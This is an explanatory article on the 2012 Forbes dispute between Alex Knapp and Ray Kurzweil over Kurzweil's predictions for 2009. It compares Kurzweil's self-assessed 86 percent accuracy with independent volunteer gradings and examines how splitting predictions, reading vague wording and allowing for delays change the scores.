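# Alex Knapp's 2012 Forbes dispute with Ray Kurzweil over his 2009 predictions

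## What did Knapp object to, and how did Kurzweil answer?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil devoted a chapter to what the world would be like in 2009. Behind his forecasts lay what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that the capacity and price-performance of information technologies grow exponentially and predictably. In October 2010 he graded the chapter's predictions himself. He counted 127 of 147, or 86 percent, as correct or "essentially correct", his term for a prediction that had not come true by the end of 2009 but that he expected to come true within a year or two. In March 2012 the journalist Alex Knapp disputed the accuracy of the predictions at Forbes, and Kurzweil replied there.

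By the time Knapp wrote, people had been scoring the predictions for more than three years, and Kurzweil had most of his answers ready. In December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Disappointment in the Future* included a list of the predictions that a member of another internet forum had compiled, and readers started scoring it in the comments. One of them counted nine of the 31 items right on a generous reading and two on a strict one. Another thought most of the list had already come true.

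### Newsweek, Anissimov and IEEE Spectrum

Newsweek brought the complaint to a mass readership in May 2009 with *I, Robot*, a profile of Kurzweil by Daniel Lyons. Lyons (2009) wrote that many of the predictions had turned out "wildly, laughably wrong" and gave a handful of examples. Kurzweil had expected the boom of the late 1990s to continue through 2009, and one American company to reach a market value above $1 trillion. He had expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second), but the fastest machine had only just passed one. He had also expected cars to drive themselves using sensors in the highway, and speech recognition to be in widespread use. Kurzweil told Lyons that he was "off by a few years". A sidebar, "Kurzweil's Crystal Ball", sorted other predictions into true and false.

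Kurzweil wrote to the magazine, complaining first that the sidebar listed only three of his many accurate predictions and a larger number of "false" ones. He then defended individual predictions. He wrote that computers in clothing and jewelry had arrived, because people wore iPod nanos on their blouses and had computers in their hearing aids. He also argued that most portable computers did lack keyboards, if music players, cameras and phones were counted. His one concession was that deaf people did not yet commonly use portable machines that turn speech into text, though he expected suitable products soon. He did not address the economy or the trillion-dollar company.

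The dispute over the supercomputer is the most instructive. In the interview, Kurzweil had counted all of Google as one supercomputer, already capable of 20 petaflops. In the letter, he instead cited Sequoia, a 20-petaflop machine that IBM was building and planned to start up in 2012. Lyons and Kurzweil had the same numbers, but Lyons measured the miss by size, as a factor of 20, while Kurzweil measured it in time. Kurzweil holds that computers double in power every year, so a factor of 20 is a little over four years of growth.

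Onlookers took sides on little evidence. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, relied on Kurzweil's letter when it called the article "something of a hack job" in *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek*. io9's *Can Ray Kurzweil's Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?* called some of the predictions "ludicrously inaccurate", though its writer had not found the sidebar that was Kurzweil's main complaint.

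In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, suggested that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 seemed wrong. According to the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that it was wrong to single out seven predictions when he had made 108. He wrote that 89 were entirely correct by the end of 2009 and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He counted three more as partially correct, two as about ten years off, and one, which he had meant as a joke, as wrong.

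Kurzweil made the same argument at more length in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, his 2010 report grading his own predictions. He says critics show selection bias when they pick out the few failures, leave out the many successes, and present the result as a track record. His example is a commentator, evidently Newsweek's, who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, omitting almost all of the 127 that Kurzweil counts as correct or essentially correct.

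This is sound as a point about rates. Even if all seven of Anissimov's items had failed, the other 101 could all have come true, for a score of 93.5 percent. People who look for failures will find some, and we learn very little from the number they find about how many there are. But a selected list can still be used to check the grading. Kurzweil rated only six of the 108 predictions below "essentially correct", so if Anissimov was right about all seven, Kurzweil's count was off by at least one. Kurzweil had to defend the disputed grades case by case, because selection bias has no bearing on whether a particular grade is right.

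Rennie examined some of these arguments, including Kurzweil's defense of his prediction that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use in 2009. Kurzweil told Anissimov that "many if not most semiconductors fabricated today" were of this kind. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a 2008 market survey, which projected that even by 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and some 6 percent of the rest. In the 2010 report Kurzweil still insisted that the prediction was not false, but he now applied "most" only to tiny mechanical devices on silicon and the image sensors in cameras. He also cited analysts who expected chips built with the newest stacking technique to reach 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015, which hardly supports the claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009.

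Kurzweil defended his prediction about eyeglasses that project images into the eye by saying that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He *had* said that telephones that translate speech would be "commonly used", and he defended this by pointing to smartphone apps that came out late in 2009 and adding that common does not mean ubiquitous. He also asked reviewers to avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words. Rennie found this hard to reconcile with defences that depend on exact wording. The complaint seems fair, because Kurzweil reads "computer" broadly but the eyeglasses sentence literally, in each case the reading that favours his prediction.

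Rennie's larger point was that Kurzweil's predictions are hard to score, even for someone who wants to be fair, because many of them combine a safe claim with a risky one. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes, but also that they would commonly be embedded in rings and earrings. He predicted that schoolchildren would use more teaching software, which they did, but also that they would talk to computers weighing under a pound while their teachers attended mainly to motivation and well-being. Rennie found a similar problem in a 2005 talk, where Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. This was false if taken literally, but if it meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, some of the audience probably had such products in their pockets already.

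Kurzweil's book makes both a modest claim about cancer and a stronger one. In his formal discussion, he says only that a new class of drugs, which cut off a tumor's blood supply, would help to reduce the disease. In a dialogue elsewhere in the book, a character from the future tells him that such treatments have stopped most forms of cancer from being major killers, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict this.

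Kurzweil also objected to Rennie's article. According to the magazine, he emphasized the word "foolproof". On 30 December 2010 the editors admitted that one of them had added the word after Rennie had reviewed the text.

His other standing defence is for predictions that come true late. He writes in the 2010 report that critics say he is off by decades or centuries, or that the thing will never happen, not that he is off by a few years. His example is his $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil grants that Kapor would then win the bet, with the money going to the foundation of Kapor's choice, but asks whose vision of the future would have been right.

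That is a reasonable question to put to Kapor, but it doesn't answer Rennie, who was willing to allow some latitude on dates and expected three-dimensional chips to spread within a few years. He objected to Kurzweil's claim that they already had. Rennie also noticed that the question fits awkwardly with Kurzweil's stated reason for taking up forecasting, which is that inventors mostly fail by bringing out a product too early or too late. By that standard, a forecast can't be off by a few years. An "essentially correct" forecast would have been of little use to a company that had staked its money on translating telephones for the middle of the decade.

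The Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving* credited Kurzweil for predicting in public, and Rennie and Anissimov for holding him to his predictions.

### The exchange at Forbes

This account of the 2012 exchange relies on published reports of the two Forbes texts, not the texts themselves. The New Atlantis reported that Knapp found most of the predictions wrong, and it reproduced one of them with his comment.

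The item is about the economy, which Lyons and Rennie had both raised before. Kurzweil had written that accelerating returns from computing "have resulted in continued economic expansion" and that falling prices had spread from the computer field to the rest of the economy because cheaper computing deeply affected virtually every sector. Knapp judged this "Wrong in every way." He wrote that the technology bubble burst soon after the book came out, that a decade of stagnation followed, and that more and better computing had arguably made possible the financial instruments behind the later collapse.

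Kurzweil had already defended a similar prediction in the 2010 report. He relied on its opening words, "Despite occasional corrections", to grade it correct. By his figures, inflation-adjusted American output grew every year from 1999 to 2008, dipped slightly in 2009, and finished the decade about 21 percent higher, so "a decade of stagnation" is too strong a description.

The growth in his table looks weaker per person. Output per person rose by about 9.5 percent over the ten years, or less than 1 percent a year. It fell in 2008 and 2009 and ended below its 2005 level. The sentence Knapp marked also lacks the phrase about corrections. As a reader in 1999 would have understood it, that sentence describes an economy still expanding in 2009, but the economy shrank by about 2.4 percent that year, so Knapp seems right to mark that part wrong.

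"In every way" is harder to justify. Knapp's comment doesn't mention prices. Kurzweil's table includes an index of prices across the whole economy, which rose by roughly 27 percent over the decade. This is evidence against general deflation, although prices can fall in many sectors while the index rises, and Kurzweil argues that such figures mostly leave out improvements in quality. The remark about financial instruments tends to support the last of the three claims, because if computing helped to bring down the banks, it had certainly affected the financial sector deeply.

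Knapp posted Kurzweil's rebuttal on his own blog, and The New Atlantis, which was critical of the predictions, conceded that it made a few good points. Adi Robertson described the rebuttal more fully in the Verge article *Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were 'unarguably accurate,' he says*. According to Robertson, Kurzweil claimed that about 80 percent of the predictions had proved correct or essentially correct. He argued that even the technologies still far from everyday use, such as self-driving cars, "were considered crazy and centuries away" when he wrote. He also described the late 1990s as primitive, with no Wikipedia, no social networks or blogs, very poor search engines and expensive mobile phones.

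The figure in the 2010 report is 86 percent. Robertson may have rounded loosely, or his 80 percent may come from the share that Kurzweil calls entirely correct, which is 78 percent. This gap matters less than the earlier change in Kurzweil's own count. In January 2010 he counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct or essentially correct, which is 94.4 percent. By the 2010 report he had divided the same predictions into 147 items, and the number falling short of "essentially correct" had risen from six to 20. Kurzweil graded his own predictions both times, within about a year, and got noticeably different totals. That is a good reason not to let either total settle the argument, even if he graded honestly.

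The other two points in the reply shift the subject somewhat, from whether a self-driving car was on the highways in 2009 to whether Kurzweil saw it coming sooner than other people did. He could be wrong about the first and still do well on the second, which a forecaster may well care about more. But judging his foresight requires knowing what others expected at the time. A commenter on *Disappointment in the Future* had written in 2008 that a proper score would need the probability Kurzweil attached to each item and somebody else's forecast of the same things for comparison. "Centuries away" is Kurzweil's memory of the opposing view, and Robertson's report names no one who held it.

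Rennie had made that sort of comparison for an older success, Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a public, worldwide computer network. Lyons had dismissed it by asking who didn't think the internet would catch on, and Kurzweil had answered "virtually everyone". Rennie found that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals of Minitel, a national online service, and that commercial services such as CompuServe had about 750,000 customers in total. But the newspaper article that gave the French figure also called the American vision of an electronic society "illusory". So the idea was less original than Kurzweil remembers, though some people did doubt it. Judging how much credit he deserves for the driverless car would take the same kind of research.

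Kurzweil's reminder about life in the 1990s is accurate, but it is weak evidence for his predictions. The blogs and social networks he lists show how fast the world changed in ten years, and a forecaster can correctly predict rapid change while being wrong about what form it will take.

Knapp's claim that most of the predictions failed also has a weakness. The New Atlantis doesn't report how many predictions he marked or how he chose them, and without both, a majority of failures among those he examined doesn't show that most of the chapter's predictions failed. Kurzweil's charge of selection bias, which he first made against lists of seven or eight predictions, applies here too. To produce a rate that both men would have to accept, someone other than Kurzweil would have to grade all the predictions or a random sample of them. Stuart Armstrong was dissatisfied with the accuracy ratings he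 had found online and set out to make his own assessment in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

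## What did independent graders find?

Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, started with a small sample in 2012. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009, drew ten at random, and graded each as true, weakly true, weakly false or false. He judged them by what the words would have meant to a reader in 1999 and gave no credit for near misses. He was lenient only about dates, accepting anything that had come true by the end of 2011, because he suspected that Kurzweil had squeezed many of the predictions into a ten-year format. As he recalled in *Assessing Kurzweil*, he found five of the ten to some extent true and four to some extent false. He could not classify the tenth, a paragraph about the underclass that was partly right and partly wrong.

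Ten paragraphs cannot settle the rate for 63, so Armstrong worked out how far they narrow it down. Let p be the share of all the paragraphs that are true. He began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A true paragraph then turns up with probability p and a false one with probability 1 − p, so five true and four false, in a given order, have probability p⁵(1 − p)⁴. He gave the unclassifiable paragraph an even chance of being false or true and added the two cases together:

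p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴ = p⁵(1 − p)⁴

The tenth paragraph drops out, so splitting it evenly has the same effect as ignoring it. The curve on the right, scaled to a total probability of 1, is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each value of p given the grades. Its mean is 6/11, or just over 54 percent, which Armstrong called excellent for a decade that included the September 11 attacks and the Great Recession.

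Kurzweil's 86 percent lies at the 99th percentile of this distribution, so if Armstrong's grades are right, there is less than a 1 percent chance that the true share is that high. Armstrong then tried changing grades in Kurzweil's favour. Counting an arguable paragraph about virtual entertainment as true lowered the self-grade to the 96th percentile, and counting the unclassifiable paragraph as true as well lowered it to the 94th. Changing a third grade lowered it to the 81st.

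The calculation accounts only for chance in which paragraphs were selected. It treats the ten grades as correct, although several readers who graded the same paragraphs found a lower accuracy rate than Armstrong did. It also compares a rate for whole paragraphs with Kurzweil's rate for smaller items. One reader urged Armstrong to use independent graders and to show some of them a reversed version of each prediction, so that "will be ubiquitous" became "will not be ubiquitous". If the agreement rates for the two versions added up to more than 100 percent, that would show a tendency to agree with whatever was written. Armstrong later recruited independent graders but did not use the reversed predictions.

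### Nine volunteers and 172 items

Armstrong looked for volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them graded predictions. According to the methodology post for *Assessing Kurzweil*, published in January 2013, Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a list of them in a different random order, to work through from the top. Volunteers could mark a statement true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or say that they could not decide. The nine graded at least ten statements each, and one of them, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172.

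The instructions described a prediction as "something that allows you to make a profit", meaning that somebody who believed it in 1999 could have done better than somebody who didn't. Volunteers had to decide what a vague word such as "routinely" would have suggested to a reader at the time, and give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt. Like Armstrong, they gave his predictions until 2011 to come true. The instructions told them not to penalise him for being obvious, so "Computers will get faster" would count as a true prediction.

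*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the full counts for the nine volunteers' 531 assessments: 146 "true", 82 "weakly true", 73 "weakly false", 172 "false" and 58 undecided. The usual summary is 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. The first figure should be 43 percent, because 42 comes from adding two percentages that had already been rounded down. Averaging the volunteers' percentages, so that each counts equally, changes the results by only about a percentage point.

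Malo Bourgon ran a second grading on Youtopia, a site where volunteers collected points for their work. About five people took part, and they were harsher, marking 30 percent of the predictions true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. They had nearly the same instructions but chose their own items, and could add a second opinion on items already graded. Armstrong and colleagues consider this less rigorous because it was neither randomised nor blinded. That concern is reasonable for who graded which items but matters less for coverage, because the volunteers graded 171 of the 172 items at least once, so the low score can't have come from grading only the failures.

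Both groups' grades fall well short of the 86 percent Kurzweil gave himself, even if every answer except a flat "false" counts as a success, including "weakly false" and "cannot decide". By that count, the nine volunteers give him 68 percent and the Youtopia group gives him 59 percent. Reaching 86 percent would require changing many of the grades or dividing the text differently.

It is harder to say whether 42 percent is a good score. Armstrong wrote that even 30 percent was much better than chance and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But when a reader asked what the chance rate was, the reply was that the comparison was a subjective impression, because the predictions are too varied to have a decent base rate. One of the volunteers warned against using the percentages for anything except a comparison with the score Kurzweil gave himself. He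 thought some of the items he had marked true were trivial, though he couldn't tell how much of that was hindsight. Comparing the scores seems to me the right way to use the 2013 results, which are much stronger evidence about Kurzweil's self-grade than about his talent.

In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues call 42 percent impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific, and they treat the result as support for Kurzweil's main model, in which computing technology keeps improving exponentially. But they think the broader version of his law of accelerating returns, which also covers the evolution of life and the whole history of technology, is almost certainly wrong, because small changes to the past could have altered the pace of both. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a worse plague could have held back Europe. The computing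 trend is less vulnerable to such changes, because it is hard to imagine the last fifty years of a technological civilisation without it.

They infer from the gap between the volunteers' grades and Kurzweil's that he does not make good use of feedback, and they advise paying more attention to his model than to his judgement. The advice about his judgement follows fairly directly from the data, but the support for the model is weaker because the volunteers' totals don't separate predictions that depend on exponential computing from those that don't. A commenter on the results, who had also graded Kurzweil's predictions, thought that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and generally done much better on software, which fits poorly with a model whose best evidence comes from hardware.

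None of these graders addresses Knapp's argument. Armstrong and colleagues come closest, in a footnote that cites Kurzweil's defence at Forbes as the source for 127 correct predictions out of 147, but Knapp's name appears there only in the web address. The footnote suggests that Kurzweil repeated his 2010 total in the reply, though it doesn't explain Robertson's "about 80 percent". The graders tested the score Kurzweil gave himself, so their results don't show whether Knapp judged his own selection of predictions fairly.

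### The quarrel over adding up votes

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from the same book. He divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned 3,078 assessments. The results were much worse, with about half of the assessments "false" and only 12 percent "true". The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Most of those five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye. Armstrong still suspected that most people's forecasts from 1999 would have done a lot worse, but he had no comparable forecasts to test this against.

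Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used both gradings in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), a defence of long-range forecasting. He had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. A common objection was that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future, so he looked for track records. He noted that the verdicts on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were split about evenly, while for 2019 the unfavourable ones outnumbered the favourable by almost three to one. He rated the overall record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with some notable hits.

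Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, thought this far too generous. In a long review of futurists published in September 2022, Luu objected that Karnofsky had rounded in Kurzweil's favour by counting "weakly true" as a success, when a prediction rated anything less than "true" is false as written. Luu also rejected the totals because graders had skipped items as they pleased, which in Luu's view made the sum of their votes "nonsensical" and a poor measure of how many predictions had come true.

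The complaint about skipping does not fit the 2013 grading. Luu writes that eight people made 506 ratings and that Armstrong rated every item. The methodology post gives nine people and 531 ratings, and the results post credits Schaefer with the complete set, so Luu may have missed a grader who made 25 ratings. The volunteers kept to their random orders with only three slips. Somebody who stopped after 20 items had therefore graded a random 20, and we can treat that person's percentages as a noisy estimate of what they would have given the whole list. Luu allows that a total could have some use if there were a system to who graded what, and random ordering seems to be such a system. For the predictions about 2019, 24 of the 34 volunteers graded everything, and Armstrong found that leaving out the four who had left gaps made no difference to two significant figures.

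Luu is right, though, that the 42 percent total is a share of verdicts, not of predictions. We would get the same figure if everyone agreed that 42 percent of the items were true, or if the graders split 42 to 58 on every item. Armstrong and colleagues blur this distinction when they write of a "correct prediction rate of 42%". Luu is also right that there were too few graders in 2013. One person supplied almost a third of the assessments, and most of the others graded only a fraction of the list.

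Luu instead averaged the grades for each item. On the predictions for 2019, where "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 5, only three of the 105 items had an average that rounded to "true", against 32 that rounded to "false". That suggests an accuracy of 3 percent instead of 12. But this average is very sensitive to dissent. If 29 of 34 volunteers call an item true and the other five call it false, its average no longer rounds to "true". A LessWrong reader who reworked the data found three true items by the average, six by the median and 14 by the most common grade. The share of predictions that count as true therefore ranges from 3 to 13 percent depending on the method, and the choice of method depends partly on how much agreement we want before we call something true.

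If we apply Luu's strict standard to the 2013 verdicts and count "weakly true" as a failure, Kurzweil's score from the nine volunteers falls from about 42 percent to 27 percent. I think Karnofsky's description of an even split is fair if "weakly true" and "weakly false" are treated the same way, but the lower number is a better measure of how often Kurzweil was plainly right.

Luu scored Kurzweil much lower still, at 4 correct predictions out of 59, or about 7 percent. Adding the borderline cases makes it 7 out of 62. But Luu was grading a different list from the one in the 2009 chapter. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86 percent claim in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu graded that list as it stood when the article appeared. It draws on several books and goes back to a voice-activated typewriter expected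 by 1985. Only 15 of its entries come under 2009, while some 40 come under 2019, the year for which Armstrong's volunteers also gave Kurzweil poor marks. Luu's score is a good reply to Diamandis, because the list Diamandis cited didn't support his figure, but it can't be used to judge whether Kurzweil graded the 147 items properly.

Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about how much credit Kurzweil should get for boldness. Karnofsky points out that Kurzweil is notorious for bold and contrarian predictions, and that even a modest hit rate on those could be valuable. Luu answers that the hits would have to be bold too, and the correct predictions in the Wikipedia list tended to be dull. Examples include that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, which had been spreading slowly for years, would be widely used. A forecaster who gets a few safe predictions right and many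 wild ones wrong has shown no special insight into the wild ones. This is a fair point about Luu's list, but that list contains only a handful of successes. Nobody has sorted the 172 items from the 2009 chapter by how surprising they were in 1999, so we can't say whether the same pattern holds there.

### The later career of the 86 percent figure

These gradings did little to slow the spread of Kurzweil's own score. By the start of 2013, about when Armstrong was publishing his results, an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation was crediting Kurzweil with a "stunning 86% accuracy rate". It described the 147 items as the predictions he had made "since the 1990's", although he had graded only his predictions for 2009. It kept his distinction between 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones. Diamandis's article used the same wording, and Luu thinks many other people took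 the claim from it.

Kurzweil used the figure himself in a Fortune interview, *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job* (Lev-Ram, 2017). He said that anyone who googled how his predictions had fared would find a 150-page paper analysing 147 of them, and that "86% were correct, 78% were exactly to the year". He specified that these were predictions about 2009, but he didn't mention in that answer that he had written the paper, and he said "correct" rather than "essentially correct". Asked for a failure, he named self-driving cars, then added that the prediction was "not completely wrong" because experimental ones had existed. The World Economic Forum (2017) republished the interview the same month.

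Later writers varied in how carefully they reported Kurzweil's 86 percent figure. Amelie (2024), in a Chinese-language profile, wrote that 144 of the 147 predictions came true, which would be 98 percent. Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil’s AI vision unfolds* called the rate of over 85 percent "claimed", but praised the predictions as quantifiable, although graders had to decide what "routinely" meant. Diamandis's newsletter put the figure in a headline, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. The article traces the figure to Kurzweil's 2010 report, but again describes the predictions as made since the 1990s.

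*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text from the University of Southern California, gives 86 percent as Kurzweil's own estimate of his accuracy and adds that some independent estimates have been much lower.

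## Why do graders of the same predictions disagree so widely?

Kurzweil and his critics often agreed about what technology people were using in 2009 but graded the same sentence differently. Much of the disagreement comes from the rules they used to turn a chapter of prose into a score.

### Dividing the text

Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel. A car would lock onto sensors in the highway, and its driver could sit back and relax. Local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". In his 2010 report, Kurzweil graded the whole passage as one item, "Wrong (about ten years off)". Armstrong's list split the highways and the local roads into separate items. One of the volunteers commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* that he had marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks even though practically every road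 was conventional in 2009.

Readers disagreed about whether splitting predictions this way was fair. One argued that "A, though B" makes two separate claims, and a grader can check both. Another replied that saying intelligent roads are mainly for long journeys already implies that local roads are ordinary, so the second sentence adds almost nothing. The second reader seems right about the roads, but splitting can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth that fails, a grader who splits them records four failures where Kurzweil might record one.

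*Assessing Kurzweil* told its volunteers to judge each statement alone and use the surrounding statements only for context. Bourgon's Youtopia volunteers did not get that instruction. Some may have marked down a trivially true sentence because the one before it was false, which would help explain their harsher total, but this is a guess.

Kurzweil did not divide the text consistently either. In one sentence of his book, he predicted that games would surround players with sights and sounds, but that a satisfactory equivalent for touch would not yet be available. He split this into two items and graded both correct. His divisions did not always favour him, since he would have gained a correct item by splitting the passage about roads in the same way.

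### Predictions with several parts

A grader who scores a whole passage as one prediction has to decide how much of it must come true. One LessWrong reader who graded Armstrong's ten paragraphs required every part of a paragraph to be true and gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 percent, whereas Armstrong had found half of them at least weakly true. The reader thought that Armstrong was passing a paragraph if most of it was correct, and that grading sentence by sentence would have raised the score. This surprised Armstrong, who had thought he was being too harsh.

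Three people graded the prediction about cables differently. Kurzweil wrote that cables were disappearing, and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would use short-range wireless. He graded this correct, noting that he had not said cables would be gone. Armstrong, whose office was full of cables, called it weakly true. Another reader went through the five devices and found Kurzweil right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. This reader thought Armstrong's grade was far too generous for a claim with so many wrong details.

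A prediction's grade can depend heavily on whether the grader scores its parts separately or requires all of them to come true. Suppose that each part has an 80 percent chance of coming true, independently of the others. A grader who scores the parts separately will arrive at about 80 percent, while one who requires all of them will pass 0.8² = 64 percent of two-part predictions and only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent of five-part ones. In practice, the parts tend to succeed or fail together, which narrows the gap, but the all-or-nothing rule still penalises forecasters for being specific and favours short, vague predictions.

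### "Common", "most" and "ubiquitous"

Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by dictating to speech recognition software, and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers. He grades this "Partially correct". He argues that the lack of good keyboards on pocket computers created a demand for dictation, and that the Dragon Dictation app quickly became popular after it reached the iPhone in December 2009. He concedes that people did not dictate most text.

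Armstrong graded the same prediction false. He had never seen anyone dictate a document of any length, and he cited a US National Institute of Standards and Technology assessment in which the software was far less accurate than humans. Both men agree that most people were typing, but Kurzweil gives himself some credit because the technology existed and was spreading. His prediction was about how much of all text would be dictated, so "false" is the better grade for the sentence as written. The difference does not affect his 86 percent, because he does not count "partially correct" predictions toward that figure.

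Armstrong graded a neighbouring prediction more generously than Kurzweil did. Kurzweil had written that spoken-language interfaces would be "ubiquitous" and that many would have animated personalities. He graded this only partially correct, because such systems were not yet ubiquitous and probably would not be for several years. Armstrong thought it described Siri, Apple's voice assistant, almost perfectly apart from the animation. He took "ubiquitous" to mean that people could find such systems everywhere, not that everyone had one, and graded the prediction weakly true. Readers objected that fewer than half of teenagers had a smartphone of any kind.

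Kurzweil's own use of "common" varies from item to item. He predicted that deaf people would commonly use portable machines that turn speech into text, and he graded this partially correct because the technology existed but few deaf people used it. In the next item, he predicted that hearing people would commonly use these machines too, because they could also translate. He graded that one correct, citing Jibbigo, a translation app for the iPhone, though it is hard to see how translation on these machines could be in common use when the machines were not. He cited Jibbigo again for his prediction that translating telephones would be "commonly used for many language pairs", which he graded essentially correct.

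A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested as an explanation that Kurzweil seems to call a thing "common" once it is on sale, regardless of its price or how few people have it. That fits his treatment of Jibbigo, but not the grade he gave his prediction about machines for deaf users.

Kurzweil also grades numerical predictions loosely. He predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, counting those inside appliances. As evidence, he estimates about 30 per home and adds about three dozen for a car. That makes about 66, but he says many homes have about 100 and grades the prediction essentially correct.

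### Late arrivals

Kurzweil's "essentially correct" grade covers about the same delay as Armstrong's two-year allowance, which ran to the end of 2011. But Kurzweil gave credit in advance for things he expected to happen soon, so his grade is also a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

Kurzweil's prediction of a 20-petaflop supercomputer shows how graders can disagree. He took the figure from his estimate of the hardware capacity of the human brain, and he graded the prediction essentially correct because of IBM's Sequoia. TOP500's *June 2012* (2012), which announced a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, put Sequoia first with 16.32 petaflops on Linpack, a standard speed test. TOP500's *November 2012* (2012) put it second, behind Titan at 17.59 petaflops. No machine on either list reached 20 petaflops on that test.

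IBM's 20 petaflops was a peak figure, the processors' theoretical maximum speed. HPCwire's *TOP500 Gets Dressed Up with New Blue Genes* (2012) reported it separately from the 16 petaflops that Sequoia delivered on the test. Kurzweil's prediction does not specify which measure to use. It came true in 2012 by peak speed, so a ten-year forecast took about thirteen years, but it was still unfulfilled that November by measured speed. It clearly missed Armstrong's deadline, because the fastest computer at the end of 2011, Japan's K computer, reached only about 10.5 petaflops.

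Kurzweil was more lenient with a related prediction, that idle computers linked over the internet would form virtual supercomputers with the capacity of the brain. He graded it correct, although the most powerful such network he cites, Folding@home, ran at 3.874 petaflops, less than a fifth of his own figure for the brain. He also mentions an estimate of 20 to 100 petaflops for Google's servers, but those were not idle machines borrowed from the public.

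Extra time helps less with the prediction about translating telephones. Jibbigo offered only Spanish and English when it appeared in October 2009, and versions for Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic followed early in 2010. The two-year allowance therefore strengthens the case that the phones handled "many language pairs", but not that they were "commonly used". Kurzweil's best evidence of use is that Jibbigo became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there, which shows interest but not regular use.

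### Easy and linked items

Forecasters can raise their scores by adding safe predictions, but people disagree about which predictions were safe. Kurzweil predicted that China would become a powerful economic player, and some readers thought this too obvious to deserve credit. One pointed out that China was already the seventh-largest economy in 1999 and the fastest-growing of the seven. Another reader replied that many fast-growing countries have stalled, as Japan did, and challenged the first to bet on China's next ten years if its growth was so obvious. The first reader declined to bet on an exact growth rate, which suggests that the earlier growth looked easier to predict once it had happened.

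Linked items cause a different problem, because one success can count several times. Kurzweil cites Apple's iTunes to support at least six items, including those on downloading media to portable devices, shopping online and limiting a purchase to certain users. These are different claims, but most of the six would have failed together if people had refused to buy music and films as files.

Statisticians have a formula for the effect. If the average correlation between any two of n items is ρ, which is 0 for unrelated items and 1 for items that always succeed or fail together, their average is only as reliable as that of

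n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent items. Nobody knows ρ for Kurzweil's predictions, but with a modest 0.1, the 172 items would be worth fewer than ten independent ones. The percentage would still describe the chapter accurately, but it would say much less about how well he would do next time.

### A worked example

The five predictions and outcomes in this table are invented. The lenient grader scores each part of a prediction separately, accepts parts that came true up to two years late, and calls a product common if one household in ten has it. The strict grader scores each prediction as a whole, requires every part to be true in 2009, and calls a product common only if more than half of households have it.

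| Invented prediction for 2009 | Invented outcome | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most phones have cameras | True by 2008 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Robots mow most lawns, though people still weed by hand | No robots, and people weed by hand | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Electronic newspapers are common | One household in ten has one | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Video doorbells are on sale | They go on sale in 2011 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
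| Kitchen scales are wireless, talk and order groceries | They are wireless and talk, but cannot order | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | 6 of 8 (75 percent) | 1 of 5 (20 percent) |

The graders agree on every fact. If the strict grader changed only one thing and split predictions into parts, the score would rise from 20 to 50 percent. Also accepting the doorbells that arrived late would raise it to 62.5 percent, and using the looser meaning of "common" as well would raise it to 75 percent.

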